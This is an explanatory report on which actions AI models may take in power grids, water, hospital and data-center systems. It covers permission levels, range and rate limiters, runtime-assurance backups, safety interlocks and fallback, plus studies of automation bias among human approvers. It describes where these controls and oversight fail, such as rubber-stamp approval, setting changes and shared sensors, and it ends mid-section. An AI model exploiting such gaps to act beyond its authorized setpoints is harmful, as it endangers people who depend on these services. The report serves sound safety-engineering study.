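# What AI systems may control and what they may only recommend in utilities, hospitals, data centers and buildings

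## The difference between an AI system that recommends and one that acts

Life-safety infrastructure is the equipment and services whose failure can directly injure or kill people: electric power, drinking water, patient care, ventilation and fire protection. Computers have run much of it for decades, and the organizations that operate it are now adding AI models to those computers. Each of these organizations, called a deployer to distinguish it from the company that built the model, has to decide whether the model may only recommend actions or may actuate equipment. If the model only recommends, nothing happens until a person carries out the recommendation. Actuating means changing the physical state of equipment, for example by opening a breaker, moving a valve or delivering a dose of a drug. The line between recommending and actuating is the automation boundary, which a deployer usually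 has to draw separately for each system and sometimes for each command.

The better-known term "critical infrastructure" refers to a different set of systems. The European Union counts eleven sectors as critical (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*), including banking and public administration, whose failure does great damage but seldom kills anyone directly. Smoke-control fans in an ordinary office tower belong to none of these sectors, but people can die if the fans fail. Data centers qualify both because they contain high-voltage equipment, cooling plant and fire suppression, and because other life-safety services depend on their computing.

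### How a machine controls a physical process

Operational technology, or OT, is the term engineers use for the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical processes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the basic unit of OT as a loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, such as room temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) makes the correction, the temperature changes, and the sensor measures again. Engineers call this closed-loop control when the cycle repeats without a person approving each action. In office ventilation, for example, when a room's temperature drifts from its setpoint, the building's controller signals a box in the ductwork to let through more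 or less air.

A supervisory system coordinates the individual loops. In a power grid, pipeline or water network, this is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. A central server polls controllers at remote sites, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, shows the readings to operators in a control room, and sends out new setpoints chosen by the operators or its own program. Loops can also be nested, so that the output of a slow loop becomes the setpoint of a fast one. An AI model with no direct connection to a valve can therefore still move it by changing the setpoint that the valve's controller follows.

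Some systems have no connection between sensor and actuator. In an example from NIST, a sensor detects high temperatures in a server room, and someone in the control center then turns on the auxiliary air conditioning. An advisory AI system works the same way, in that its output affects equipment only if a person acts on it.

The Purdue model, the usual way to map these systems, sorts an organization's machines and networks into levels from 0, the physical equipment, to 5, the corporate network. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, wrote guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) with seven partner agencies and applied the model to show where AI is typically used.

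| Purdue level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of the data that models learn from |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
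| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, archives of operating data | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that analyze data and streamline office work |

Predictive models dominate from level 0 to level 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the deployer has exported from the OT network. A model's level determines how fast it must respond and what it can reach, but what it may do is a separate decision. The levels in the table are not a scale of permission, since load balancing at level 1 is already a form of action, while most of the uses at levels 2 and 3 are advice.

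### Four levels of permission

That decision has roughly four options. The AI can inform a person about the state of the equipment, propose a specific action for a person to carry out, act only after a person approves, or act by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

Take a single command. A transformer in a substation is running hot, and opening one circuit breaker would disconnect it.

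If the AI only informs, it warns the operator that the transformer is heating faster than its load explains, but it doesn't recommend whether to open the breaker. She checks other readings, decides to open it, and sends the command through the SCADA system, as she did before the AI was installed. She or anyone else whose agreement the utility's procedures require can stop the action.

If the AI can only recommend, the operator's screen shows which breaker to open, but she has to enter the command herself. If she does nothing, the breaker stays closed. The model can't send commands to the breaker, so a faulty or hijacked model could open it only if she followed its recommendation.

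On the screen, a system that acts after approval looks almost the same as one that only recommends. The model prepares the command, the operator clicks a button, and software sends it. In this arrangement, called human in the loop, the action cannot proceed until a person approves it. The operator can refuse, and a sensible design treats silence as refusal. But the model's command now has a connection it can travel over, and only software that checks for the click holds it back. The deployer is relying on that check as well as on the operator's judgment.

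Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the model opens the breaker and the operator sees that it has opened. She can take control from the model beforehand if she sees trouble coming, or close the breaker again afterwards, but by then the electricity has already shifted to other lines. Reclosing the breaker does not undo a cascade of failures, which, according to NIST, can start when the loss of power at one transmission substation unbalances a grid.

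At all four levels, the system may have a safety interlock, a separate mechanism that blocks or forces an action regardless of what the main controller commands. How far such technical limits can constrain an AI model is a separate subject.

Published scales divide the range between recommending and acting in different ways. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 goes from "insight" through "collaboration" and "operation" to "fully autonomous." At the collaboration level, a person vets and carries out the machine's recommendation. At the next level, the machine decides under human oversight. The scale has no separate level for a machine that acts after a person approves. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, by Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026), does include one. It describes a group of language-model agents being tested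 at a site of the mining company Eramet, with three settings: suggestion, approval and automatic. The automatic setting covers only reversible actions that the company has authorized in advance. Sharma and Pursiainen add an arrangement with no routine human involvement, for tasks such as balancing loads within milliseconds, and another in which people set goals and limits and the AI works within them. A company that promises "human oversight" could mean either side of the distinction they consider crucial: a human in the loop, whose approval is part of the decision, or a human on the loop, who can override it.

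Supervision also depends on time. If the breaker opens and the consequences arrive within a second, the person watching has no time to intervene, and the system is in effect fully autonomous. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), makes time central to its classification. It distinguishes lower-autonomy systems from higher-autonomy ones by whether a person can realistically check an output before it takes effect.

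Their second axis is how much damage a failure would do, which matters because bad advice can also cause damage. Their example is an AI system that studies maintenance records at a nuclear plant and recommends which turbine maintenance to cut. The system controls nothing, but if its advice is bad, the turbine trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor and place demands on its safety systems that the plant's designers wanted to keep rare.

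### What a learned model changes

Automatic devices have long acted without a person approving each action. A sprinkler head opens when heat breaks a glass bulb, and a thermostat runs a boiler all winter. In a substation, a protective relay opens the breaker when the current passes a set limit. NIST notes that such devices usually have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control center. They must act on their own because some processes need faster and more regular responses than people can manage. If an operator had to approve each relay trip, the approval would usually come after the equipment had burned.

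These are all conventional automation, which follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. Machines already act alone, so the open question about AI is which actions a model that has learned its behavior from data may take. According to the NRC plan, a reactor protection system operates when a measurement crosses a predefined limit, whereas training determines both when an autonomous system acts and what it does.

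A relay that trips at the wrong current has an incorrect setting that an engineer can find. The three nuclear regulators observe that reactor operators can memorize the logic circuits they work with and spot one that malfunctions. Many AI systems have no comparable logic for operators to memorize.

The difficulty becomes a formal problem when someone has to certify the equipment. The main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by integrity level, and a higher level requires a lower probability of dangerous failure. In 2024 the three regulators wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They did not think testing could solve this, because most AI systems have far too many internal states to cover. And if a model keeps learning in service, its earlier test results apply only to the version that was tested.

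The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report TR 5469, notes that a model's quality is limited by its training data, and that further learning from ordinary operation can pull it toward common cases and away from the extreme ones that matter most for safety. There is also often no specification to test the model against. An engineer can write down how a relay must behave and then check it, but deployers tend to use machine learning where nobody could write down the required behavior.

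TR 5469 classifies AI by technology and usage. The technology classes run from I, which engineers can develop and review with existing safety methods, to III, which they cannot. The usage levels run from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions inside a safety function, to D, where it sits outside the safety function and cannot interfere with it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to an AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result. A separate emergency shutdown system, built on conventional logic, can take the same inputs but does not depend on the AI. This puts the AI at level D, where its designers may update it while it runs.

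The standard is moving in the same direction. A third edition of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), would replace the 2010 edition and clarify how far it applies to AI. Voting closed on November 13, 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. BSI, the British standards body, posted a draft under the same title that applies to class I software, to class II only in combination with extra requirements from another document, and not to class III.

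A learned controller might well outperform fixed rules on average and still be impossible to certify, because certification depends on what an engineer can demonstrate about it. The nuclear regulators don't rule out an AI system just because that proof is missing. They accept that its benefits can outweigh a tolerable failure, as when a robot handles material inside a sealed glove box and spares workers a radiation dose.

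### The boundary on paper and the boundary in use

Suppose the operator with the approval button gets thirty requests a shift from a model that has been right for months. Reading each one takes time, and she has to explain any refusal, so after a while she approves them without reading them carefully. The utility's documents still describe a human in the loop, but in practice the model now opens breakers by itself. This is arguably worse than openly letting the model act under supervision, because everyone else believes that somebody is checking.

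This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, even against other evidence, is called automation bias. The three nuclear regulators warn that people who come to trust an AI system completely will in effect skip their own checks and stop serving as a backup to it. They also describe operators who do the opposite and second-guess everything the system does. CISA and ASD's ACSC worry that staff who rely on AI will gradually lose the manual skills they would need when it fails. Researchers have studied separately how often human reviewers catch errors.

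The boundary between recommending and acting can also move without any change in people's habits. In the Eramet prototype, each agent can be set to suggest, ask for approval or act automatically in each type of situation. The design also calls for independent checks against safety rules, but Guerin and colleagues report that the prototype does not yet enforce them at run time, so the setting alone determines whether a dangerous action is escalated to a person. The stakes are low for now because the agents answer dispatchers' questions about production, taking between 70 and 130 seconds on the four queries the researchers measured, while conventional equipment handles millisecond control. In a system that operated machinery, changing one setting would let an agent act without approval, with no new wiring for an inspector to notice.

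### Grades of evidence

Claims about what AI controls in life-safety infrastructure rest on four kinds of support. The best is a documented deployment, which describes a particular system in use at a named organization. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster describe GridOptions, an AI-based tool in the control room of the transmission operator TenneT. They class it as decision support, which means it recommends rather than acts.

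A stated policy is weaker because it records only an intention. The Eramet design requires human validation before any destructive action, but its safety checks are unfinished, which shows that a requirement can be written well before it is enforced. Voluntary guidance is about as weak, and the document from CISA and its partners expressly imposes no requirements. A rule, meaning a law or a binding standard, carries more force once it applies, but it doesn't show whether deployers follow it.

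Finally, there are vendors' descriptions of their own products. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), on the website of the European electricity industry's association, describes a supplier's "agentic AI layer" that runs a utility's grid-analysis tools and briefs its operators. Such a description is decent evidence of what a product is for, but it doesn't establish what a given utility lets the product do, and the supplier may not be the one who decides that. CISA and ASD's ACSC count some rule-based automation as non-learning AI, so an announcement that AI runs a plant may refer to rules that an engineer wrote decades ago.

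Few deployments are documented, partly for security reasons. The same agencies tell operators to protect logic diagrams, operating sequences and safety-related information, which stay useful to attackers for years. A public list of the commands an AI model may send to a city's substations would help anyone planning to hijack the model. The nuclear industry also had little to report in 2024, when the three regulators wrote that experience with AI in safety and security applications was limited and most of the activity was research. Some deployers may also lack full records of their own systems. Guerin and colleagues cite forensic work on AI agents already in service, in which investigators often could not establish from production logs alone which tool an agent had called or what instructions it had passed.

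## How control systems limit what an AI model can do

A deployer that lets an AI model send commands can still restrict which ones reach the equipment. A one-way network connection, a list of permitted setpoints, a limiter, the equipment's own controller or a safety interlock may block or change a command before it reaches a valve. A fallback takes over if the model fails. Engineers can build these safeguards without being able to inspect the model's workings, because each safeguard deals only with the command and the state of the plant.

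In this example, an AI model chooses the water temperature for a plant that chills water to cool a hall of servers. Warmer water saves electricity, but if it is too warm the servers overheat. All the numbers for this plant are invented.

### Read-only data and named setpoints

The strictest arrangement gives the model no path to the equipment. The plant's network sends readings out, and nothing can come back the same way. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends this kind of export because an AI system with a permanent connection into the plant also gives attackers a permanent route. Adding a return path removes the restriction. For example, an engineer might write a script that copies the model's recommendations into the SCADA system to avoid retyping them, which would let the model operate the plant.

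A deployer that wants the model to act can give it write permission for named setpoints only. The model in a cooling plant, for example, may be allowed to change the chilled-water setpoint but not to stop a pump, silence an alarm or edit its own limits. The controller or a gateway in front of it has to enforce these permissions, because telling a language model in its prompt to leave the pumps alone doesn't remove its ability to switch them off. The model also needs its own login, since a controller can't apply separate permissions to a model and an operator who share one.

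An AI model that is allowed to change only a few settings can still control a lot of equipment. When control loops are nested, permission to change the water temperature setpoint indirectly lets the model move every valve and compressor that follows it.

### Range and rate limits

The limiter works on the number itself. It clips the model's proposed value *p* to a range from *L* to *U*, and then clips the result so that it lies within *r* of the previous setpoint *s*:

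*x* = min(*U*, max(*L*, *p*))

new setpoint = min(*s* + *r*, max(*s* − *r*, *x*))

Suppose a setpoint must stay between 7 and 12 °C, is currently 9 °C, and may change by at most 0.5 °C every five minutes. If the model proposes 14 °C, the range limit reduces it to 12 °C. The rate limit then allows only values from 8.5 to 9.5 °C, so the limiter sends 9.5 °C.

The limiter handles a single bad command well. But if the model keeps proposing 14, the limiter sends 9.5, 10.0, 10.5, 11.0, 11.5 and 12.0, taking the setpoint to the top of its range in half an hour without any step that looks unusual. The slow rise does give an operator who is watching time to notice. The formula also discards a useful warning that the model has asked for a temperature above the permitted range six times in a row. A deployer can set an alarm for such repeated requests or cap the total movement per hour.

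The order of the two lines also matters. If an operator has set 13.0 by hand and the model then proposes 14, the first line gives 12, but the second raises it to 12.5, which is outside the range. Reversing the order would keep the value in range but break the rate limit, so the designer has to decide which limit takes priority.

Choosing the limits *L* and *U* is harder than applying them. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it only mimics the limiter, which defeats the purpose of installing the model. This gives deployers a reason to widen the limits, but very wide limits stop only absurd commands. The right limits also change with the plant, and the formula does not adjust them. Cooling water at 12 °C, for example, may be safe while a data hall is half empty but unsafe once it is full of servers.

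Even well-chosen limits don't account for momentum. According to TR 5469, limiting the output is usually the wrong method for systems that respond slowly, because the danger depends on the state of the equipment, which doesn't change as soon as the command does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting things, but it can't stop in time. The paper therefore counts a state as safe only if the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely from there.

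The same thing can happen in the server hall. Suppose the air entering the servers is at 26 °C and must stay below 32 °C. A surge in computing is heating it by 0.5 °C a minute, and the chillers need 15 minutes to cool the water from 12 °C to 7 °C. If the air keeps warming at that rate until the cold water arrives, it will reach 32 °C in 12 minutes, so it is already too late to start the chillers even though every reading is still within limits. They would have had to start before the air reached 24.5 °C.

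### The local controller's check

The equipment's local controller can check a command against the plant's current state. It might reject a warmer setpoint while the server air is above 24 °C, any change while a pump is off, or any command more than a minute old. These are conventional rules that an engineer can read and test. Unlike the fixed range, they become stricter when conditions get worse.

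A control system's limits work only if its sensors are accurate. If a thermometer hangs in a cold draft and reads 22 °C when the air reaching the servers is 28 °C, the model and the controller can both work as designed and still overheat the hall. A second thermometer in another location helps in a way that more checks on the same reading don't. CISA also suggests training staff to compare AI output with other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear.

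A related problem arises when the model encounters a situation that its training data didn't cover. TR 5469 warns that simple bounds on each input are unlikely to detect this, especially when there are many inputs. Each reading can be ordinary even when the combination is new. A second learned model might detect such cases, but the deployer then has to show that this monitor is sufficiently independent of the model it monitors.

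### Runtime assurance

Instead of trimming a doubtful command, a control system can take control away from the model. In runtime assurance, a complex controller runs the equipment as long as that is safe, and a simpler one that engineers have verified takes over when it isn't. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, traces to work by Sha in 2001. A decision module sits between the two controllers. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its rule as a formula, which in words is:

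command sent = the complex controller's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup command

The complex controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then leveled the wings and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without identifying why the pilot was flying badly, and a system that guards against an AI model's errors can likewise work without identifying their cause.

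The verified backup controller doesn't have to perform as well as the learned controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller may be more capable, but its authority over the equipment is conditional. In the server hall, the backup could be a crude rule that sets the water to 7 °C and runs every chiller at full power. This would waste electricity, but that hardly matters if the backup seldom runs.

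Engineers must prove that the backup can bring the plant back to safety from every state in which it might take over, given the real limits and delays of the equipment. The model may keep control only while the plant is in one of those states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that if engineers overestimate this set of states, the switch to the backup can come too late for recovery. If they underestimate it, the backup takes over too early and the deployer loses the performance it bought the model for.

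In the paper's experiment, a controller trained by imitation drove a small wheeled robot along a path, using recoverable regions calculated in advance. The arrangement kept the robot safe even when faults were injected, and the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most. Computing time is therefore not much of an obstacle, at least for a system this simple. Two numbers describe the robot's error: its distance from the path and the direction it is facing. A water network involves far more, so its recoverable region would be much harder to calculate.

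Some designs avoid an abrupt switch between controllers. A safety filter changes a command only as much as needed to keep the system safe, but Jäger and colleagues note that near the edge of the safe region it can turn on and off rapidly and wear out the actuators. Blending, which mixes the commands of both controllers in changing proportions, is smoother but harder to prove safe, partly because the two commands can cancel each other out.

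All these proofs concern a mathematical model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the plant differs much from that model. For example, a chiller that has lost a fifth of its capacity to mineral scale won't cool the hall back down in the calculated time. A diagram that shows the backup as a separate box also doesn't establish that the backup is independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety analysis still has to examine, including shared sensors, power, processors and communication. If the AI model and the backup run on the same server, one fault can disable both.

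### Why safety functions stay separate from ordinary control

The safety interlock is the last barrier, and in the process industries it is usually part of a safety instrumented system. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) gives the example of a pressure vessel. Sensors measure the pressure, a programmable safety controller applies an if-then rule, and a shutdown valve closes if the rule's condition is met. The ordinary control system should not be able to override the interlock, just as a ventilation program should not be able to override a fire alarm.

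The case for separation rests largely on multiplying failure rates. Suppose ordinary control lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the interlock fails on one demand in a thousand. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. This calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent. If both systems read the same pressure sensor, and that sensor sticks at a normal value once in a century, the accident can happen once in a century however good the safety logic is.

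The calculation also shows how an AI model can do harm from outside the safety function. If the model runs the vessel closer to its limit, so that the interlock has to act once a month, an accident would be expected about every 83 years with the same interlock. TR 5469 assigns usage level C to AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, and gives the example of a model that changes how often the safety system has to act. An energy optimizer that pushes equipment toward its limits therefore belongs at level C rather than level D, even if it has no connection to the interlock.

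A deployer also cannot make up the difference by claiming a near-perfect interlock. Under the 2025 draft of IEC 61508's third edition, the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for a single safety system that acts only occasionally is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands. Adding an identical copy helps less than it seems to. *GURU* reports that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every copy, and that the established defense is to use systems with different designs.

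Keeping the safety function separate from the AI model also lets a deployer retrain the model every month without verifying the safety function again, as long as the new model doesn't put more demands on that function than the safety analysis assumed.

### What the standards allow a learned model to do

According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog from the chip maker Analog Devices, the software part of IEC 61508's 2010 edition advises against AI above the lowest safety integrity level and makes no recommendation for or against it at the lowest. This entry gives little support for a general rule about learned models, because TR 5469 lists it as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", one technique among many in a table of software design methods, and adds that it is under review.

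TR 5469 is more detailed, but its guidance isn't binding. It notes that established safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. Under its scheme, a model that engineers can't fully develop with existing safety methods may still serve in a safety function if they find additional methods that reduce the risk enough. Otherwise, the model has to stay at level D. At every other level, the model may learn only during development, which excludes a controller that keeps learning in service from those levels.

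Binding wording is being drafted in ISO/IEC TS 22440, the series that will succeed TR 5469. The first part will set requirements for both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The third part will contain worked examples, and the comment period on a draft of it closed on April 11, 2026, according to Serbia's standards body. The second part of the revised IEC 61508 reached the final-text stage on May 29, 2026, according to Albania's standards directorate. Certifiers will work from the 2010 edition until the new one is published.

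IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries, such as chemical plants. Myklebust and colleagues expected AI to be used in the safety functions it covers only in rare cases. They saw more immediate use for AI as an engineer's assistant, for instance in classifying equipment failures. If AI were used in a safety function, engineers would have to add steps for analyzing the risks it introduces, preparing data, training, watching for drift and deciding when to retrain. No functional safety standard covered those steps in October 2024. The assessment predates IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the current full set of IEC 61511.

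Developers who want to put a learned model inside a safety function have no agreed method for arguing that it is safe. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution IET, describes a gap between how developers build AI and the techniques that safety standards recommend, and calls for alternative safety arguments to fill it. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers it an open question how to verify machine-learning components for such uses. It is usually easier to keep the safety function conventional and let the model optimize within the limits that function enforces.

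### Fallback

When the model fails or someone turns it off, the plant has to return to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA advises operators to define in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the plant switches back. Operators also have to decide what the equipment should do at the moment of the switch.

If the model crashes, a fixed default of 7 °C is safer for the server hall than holding the last setpoint. Holding the setpoint is easiest, but it would leave the water at 12.0 °C if the model had gradually raised it that far. If the default passes through the same rate limiter as the model's commands, the setpoint takes ten steps, or 50 minutes, to fall from 12.0 °C to 7 °C. Either the fallback command has to bypass the limiter, or the limiter has to let the water get colder faster than it gets warmer.

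Another possible backup, which TR 5469 mentions, is to switch everything off. This suits a machine tool, but stopping a hospital ventilator or a city's water pumps is dangerous, so these need a backup that can keep running.

A fallback to conventional or manual control may not work if nobody has rehearsed it. Perhaps the old control program last ran two years ago, and since then the staff have replaced a pump and the operator who knew how to run the plant by hand has retired. The deployer may also have used the AI's efficiency gains to cool more servers with the same chillers, so conventional control might not be able to hold the temperature. The deployer can test the fallback by deliberately switching the model off under full load on a hot day, with people standing by, and timing how long the plant takes to settle.

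## Whether human approval catches errors

A mistaken command can pass every limiter, local check and interlock. For example, an AI model might recommend disconnecting a healthy transformer instead of the overheating one beside it, at a time when the grid can spare either. To catch such mistakes, deployers usually require a person to approve the command before it goes out.

### What a reviewer needs

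An operator can reject a bad recommendation only if she has time to examine it, information that doesn't come from the model, the skill to judge what should happen instead, and the authority to refuse without being penalized.

If a badly designed screen shows only the model's summary of a transformer's condition, the person approving the model's recommendation can check that it fits the summary, but not that the summary is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a model more as its output becomes harder to check.

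People's authority to reject an AI's recommendation depends on what happens to them when they do. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in trauma care, nine emergency physicians said they liked clear recommendations but worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with one, especially if the recommendation stayed in the patient's record. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that under malpractice law doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one.

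### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a model in a hypothetical grid control room makes 600 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, and one operator has to approve or refuse each of them. She has 72 seconds for each one if she does nothing else. She can't easily hand the job to a colleague, because a control-room team usually has three to five dispatchers, according to a webinar from NASPI (2021), a North American grid-measurement group.

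If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, she faces six errors a shift, and if she catches 70% of them, 1.8 get through on average. The general formula is:

errors that get through = recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

| Recommendations per shift | Time for each | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 72 seconds | 1% | 70% | 1.8 |
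| 1,200 | 36 seconds | 1% | 70% | 3.6 |
| 1,200 | 36 seconds | 1% | 40% | 7.2 |
| 600 | 72 seconds | 0.1% | 10% | 0.54 |

Doubling the volume doubles the missed errors even if the operator still catches the same share of errors, which is unlikely when she has half the time for each review. If her catch rate also drops to 40%, four times as many errors get through as in the first row.

In the last row the model is ten times more accurate, but the operator has come to trust it and catches only one error in ten. Fewer errors get through than before, almost entirely because the model improved. Without any review, 0.6 errors per shift would get through. The operator now catches one error about every 17 shifts, during which she reads about 10,000 recommendations.

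She will also refuse some good recommendations. If she refuses 2% of them, then in the first row she turns down about 12 good recommendations a shift and 4.2 bad ones. Roughly three quarters of her refusals are mistakes, and a manager who reads the log may well tell her to be less cautious. Leaving aside the cost of her time, review does more good than harm when

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K*

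where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those she catches, *H* the harm from a wrong action, *f* the share of good recommendations she refuses, and *K* the cost of refusing a good one. In the first row, a wrong action has to be about 2.8 times as costly as a needless refusal. In the last row it has to be about 200 times as costly. Blacking out a hospital might meet that test, but most routine adjustments wouldn't.

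### Experiments with wrong advice

Most of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers can put wrong advice into a written case without endangering anyone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Seeing the AI's answer raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

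In 48 of those decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 64.6% of them, close to the 70% in the example above. They resisted the AI's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the citations supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The samples are small, and the cases with convincing citations may have been harder. The test conditions also favored the reviewers, because everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and the 64.6% leaves out cases in which physician and AI were both wrong. An operator who sees the recommendation first would probably do worse.

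In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Sánchez cautions that real systems err far less often and that no patient's care depended on the readings. But frequent errors might make readers more suspicious, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

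Training people in AI does not reliably prevent them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Those given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

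Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. People may also have trouble noticing when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so asking reviewers how much the AI influenced them won't show whether it made them more or less accurate.

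An approval step also can't catch a problem the model fails to flag, because there is no recommendation to review. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set with many errors. Still, if the same happens in a control room, an operator who relies on the model to flag hot transformers may stop looking for the ones it misses.

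Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A second human approver who sees the first one's decision may therefore add less protection than if the two caught errors independently.

People also reject good advice. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This weakens the case for human approval, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can make the combined result worse. But a physician and a model diagnosing a written case usually have the same information, while a grid operator may have information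 that the model lacks, such as a phone call saying that a repair crew is working on a line.

### Studies in grid control rooms

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, have tested an AI recommender called ACAT in a simulated grid control room. The tool proposes a sequence of actions to prevent overloads or voltage problems. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), one experienced power engineer solved grid problems with and without it. He mostly ignored the recommendations and worked from the operations manual and his own knowledge. One reason was that ACAT identified equipment by number, while operators use substation names, so he would have had to translate each recommendation before acting on it. His performance didn't change noticeably with the tool, and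 his heart rate suggested slightly more mental effort.

A single participant can't show how operators behave in general. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports further experiments with operations engineers, which scored the cost and risk of their actions. A person using the recommender did at least as well as a person without it in 57% of scenarios, and better than the AI alone in 83%. Human judgment evidently improved on this tool, but the tool seems to have made the person's actions worse in the other 43% of scenarios. Both studies measured how well people solved grid problems. To measure a catch rate like the one in the example, researchers would have to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the operators refused.

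Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators considered automation essential for balancing an increasingly volatile grid, but they also raised concerns about reliability, stress and skill requirements, partly because of past experience with too many tools and outdated systems. The survey covers attitudes and doesn't measure whether operators catch errors.

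### Does overseeing a machine erode the skill it requires?

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes it, the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose skill and awareness of the situation, which leaves them least prepared for the rare case when they must intervene.

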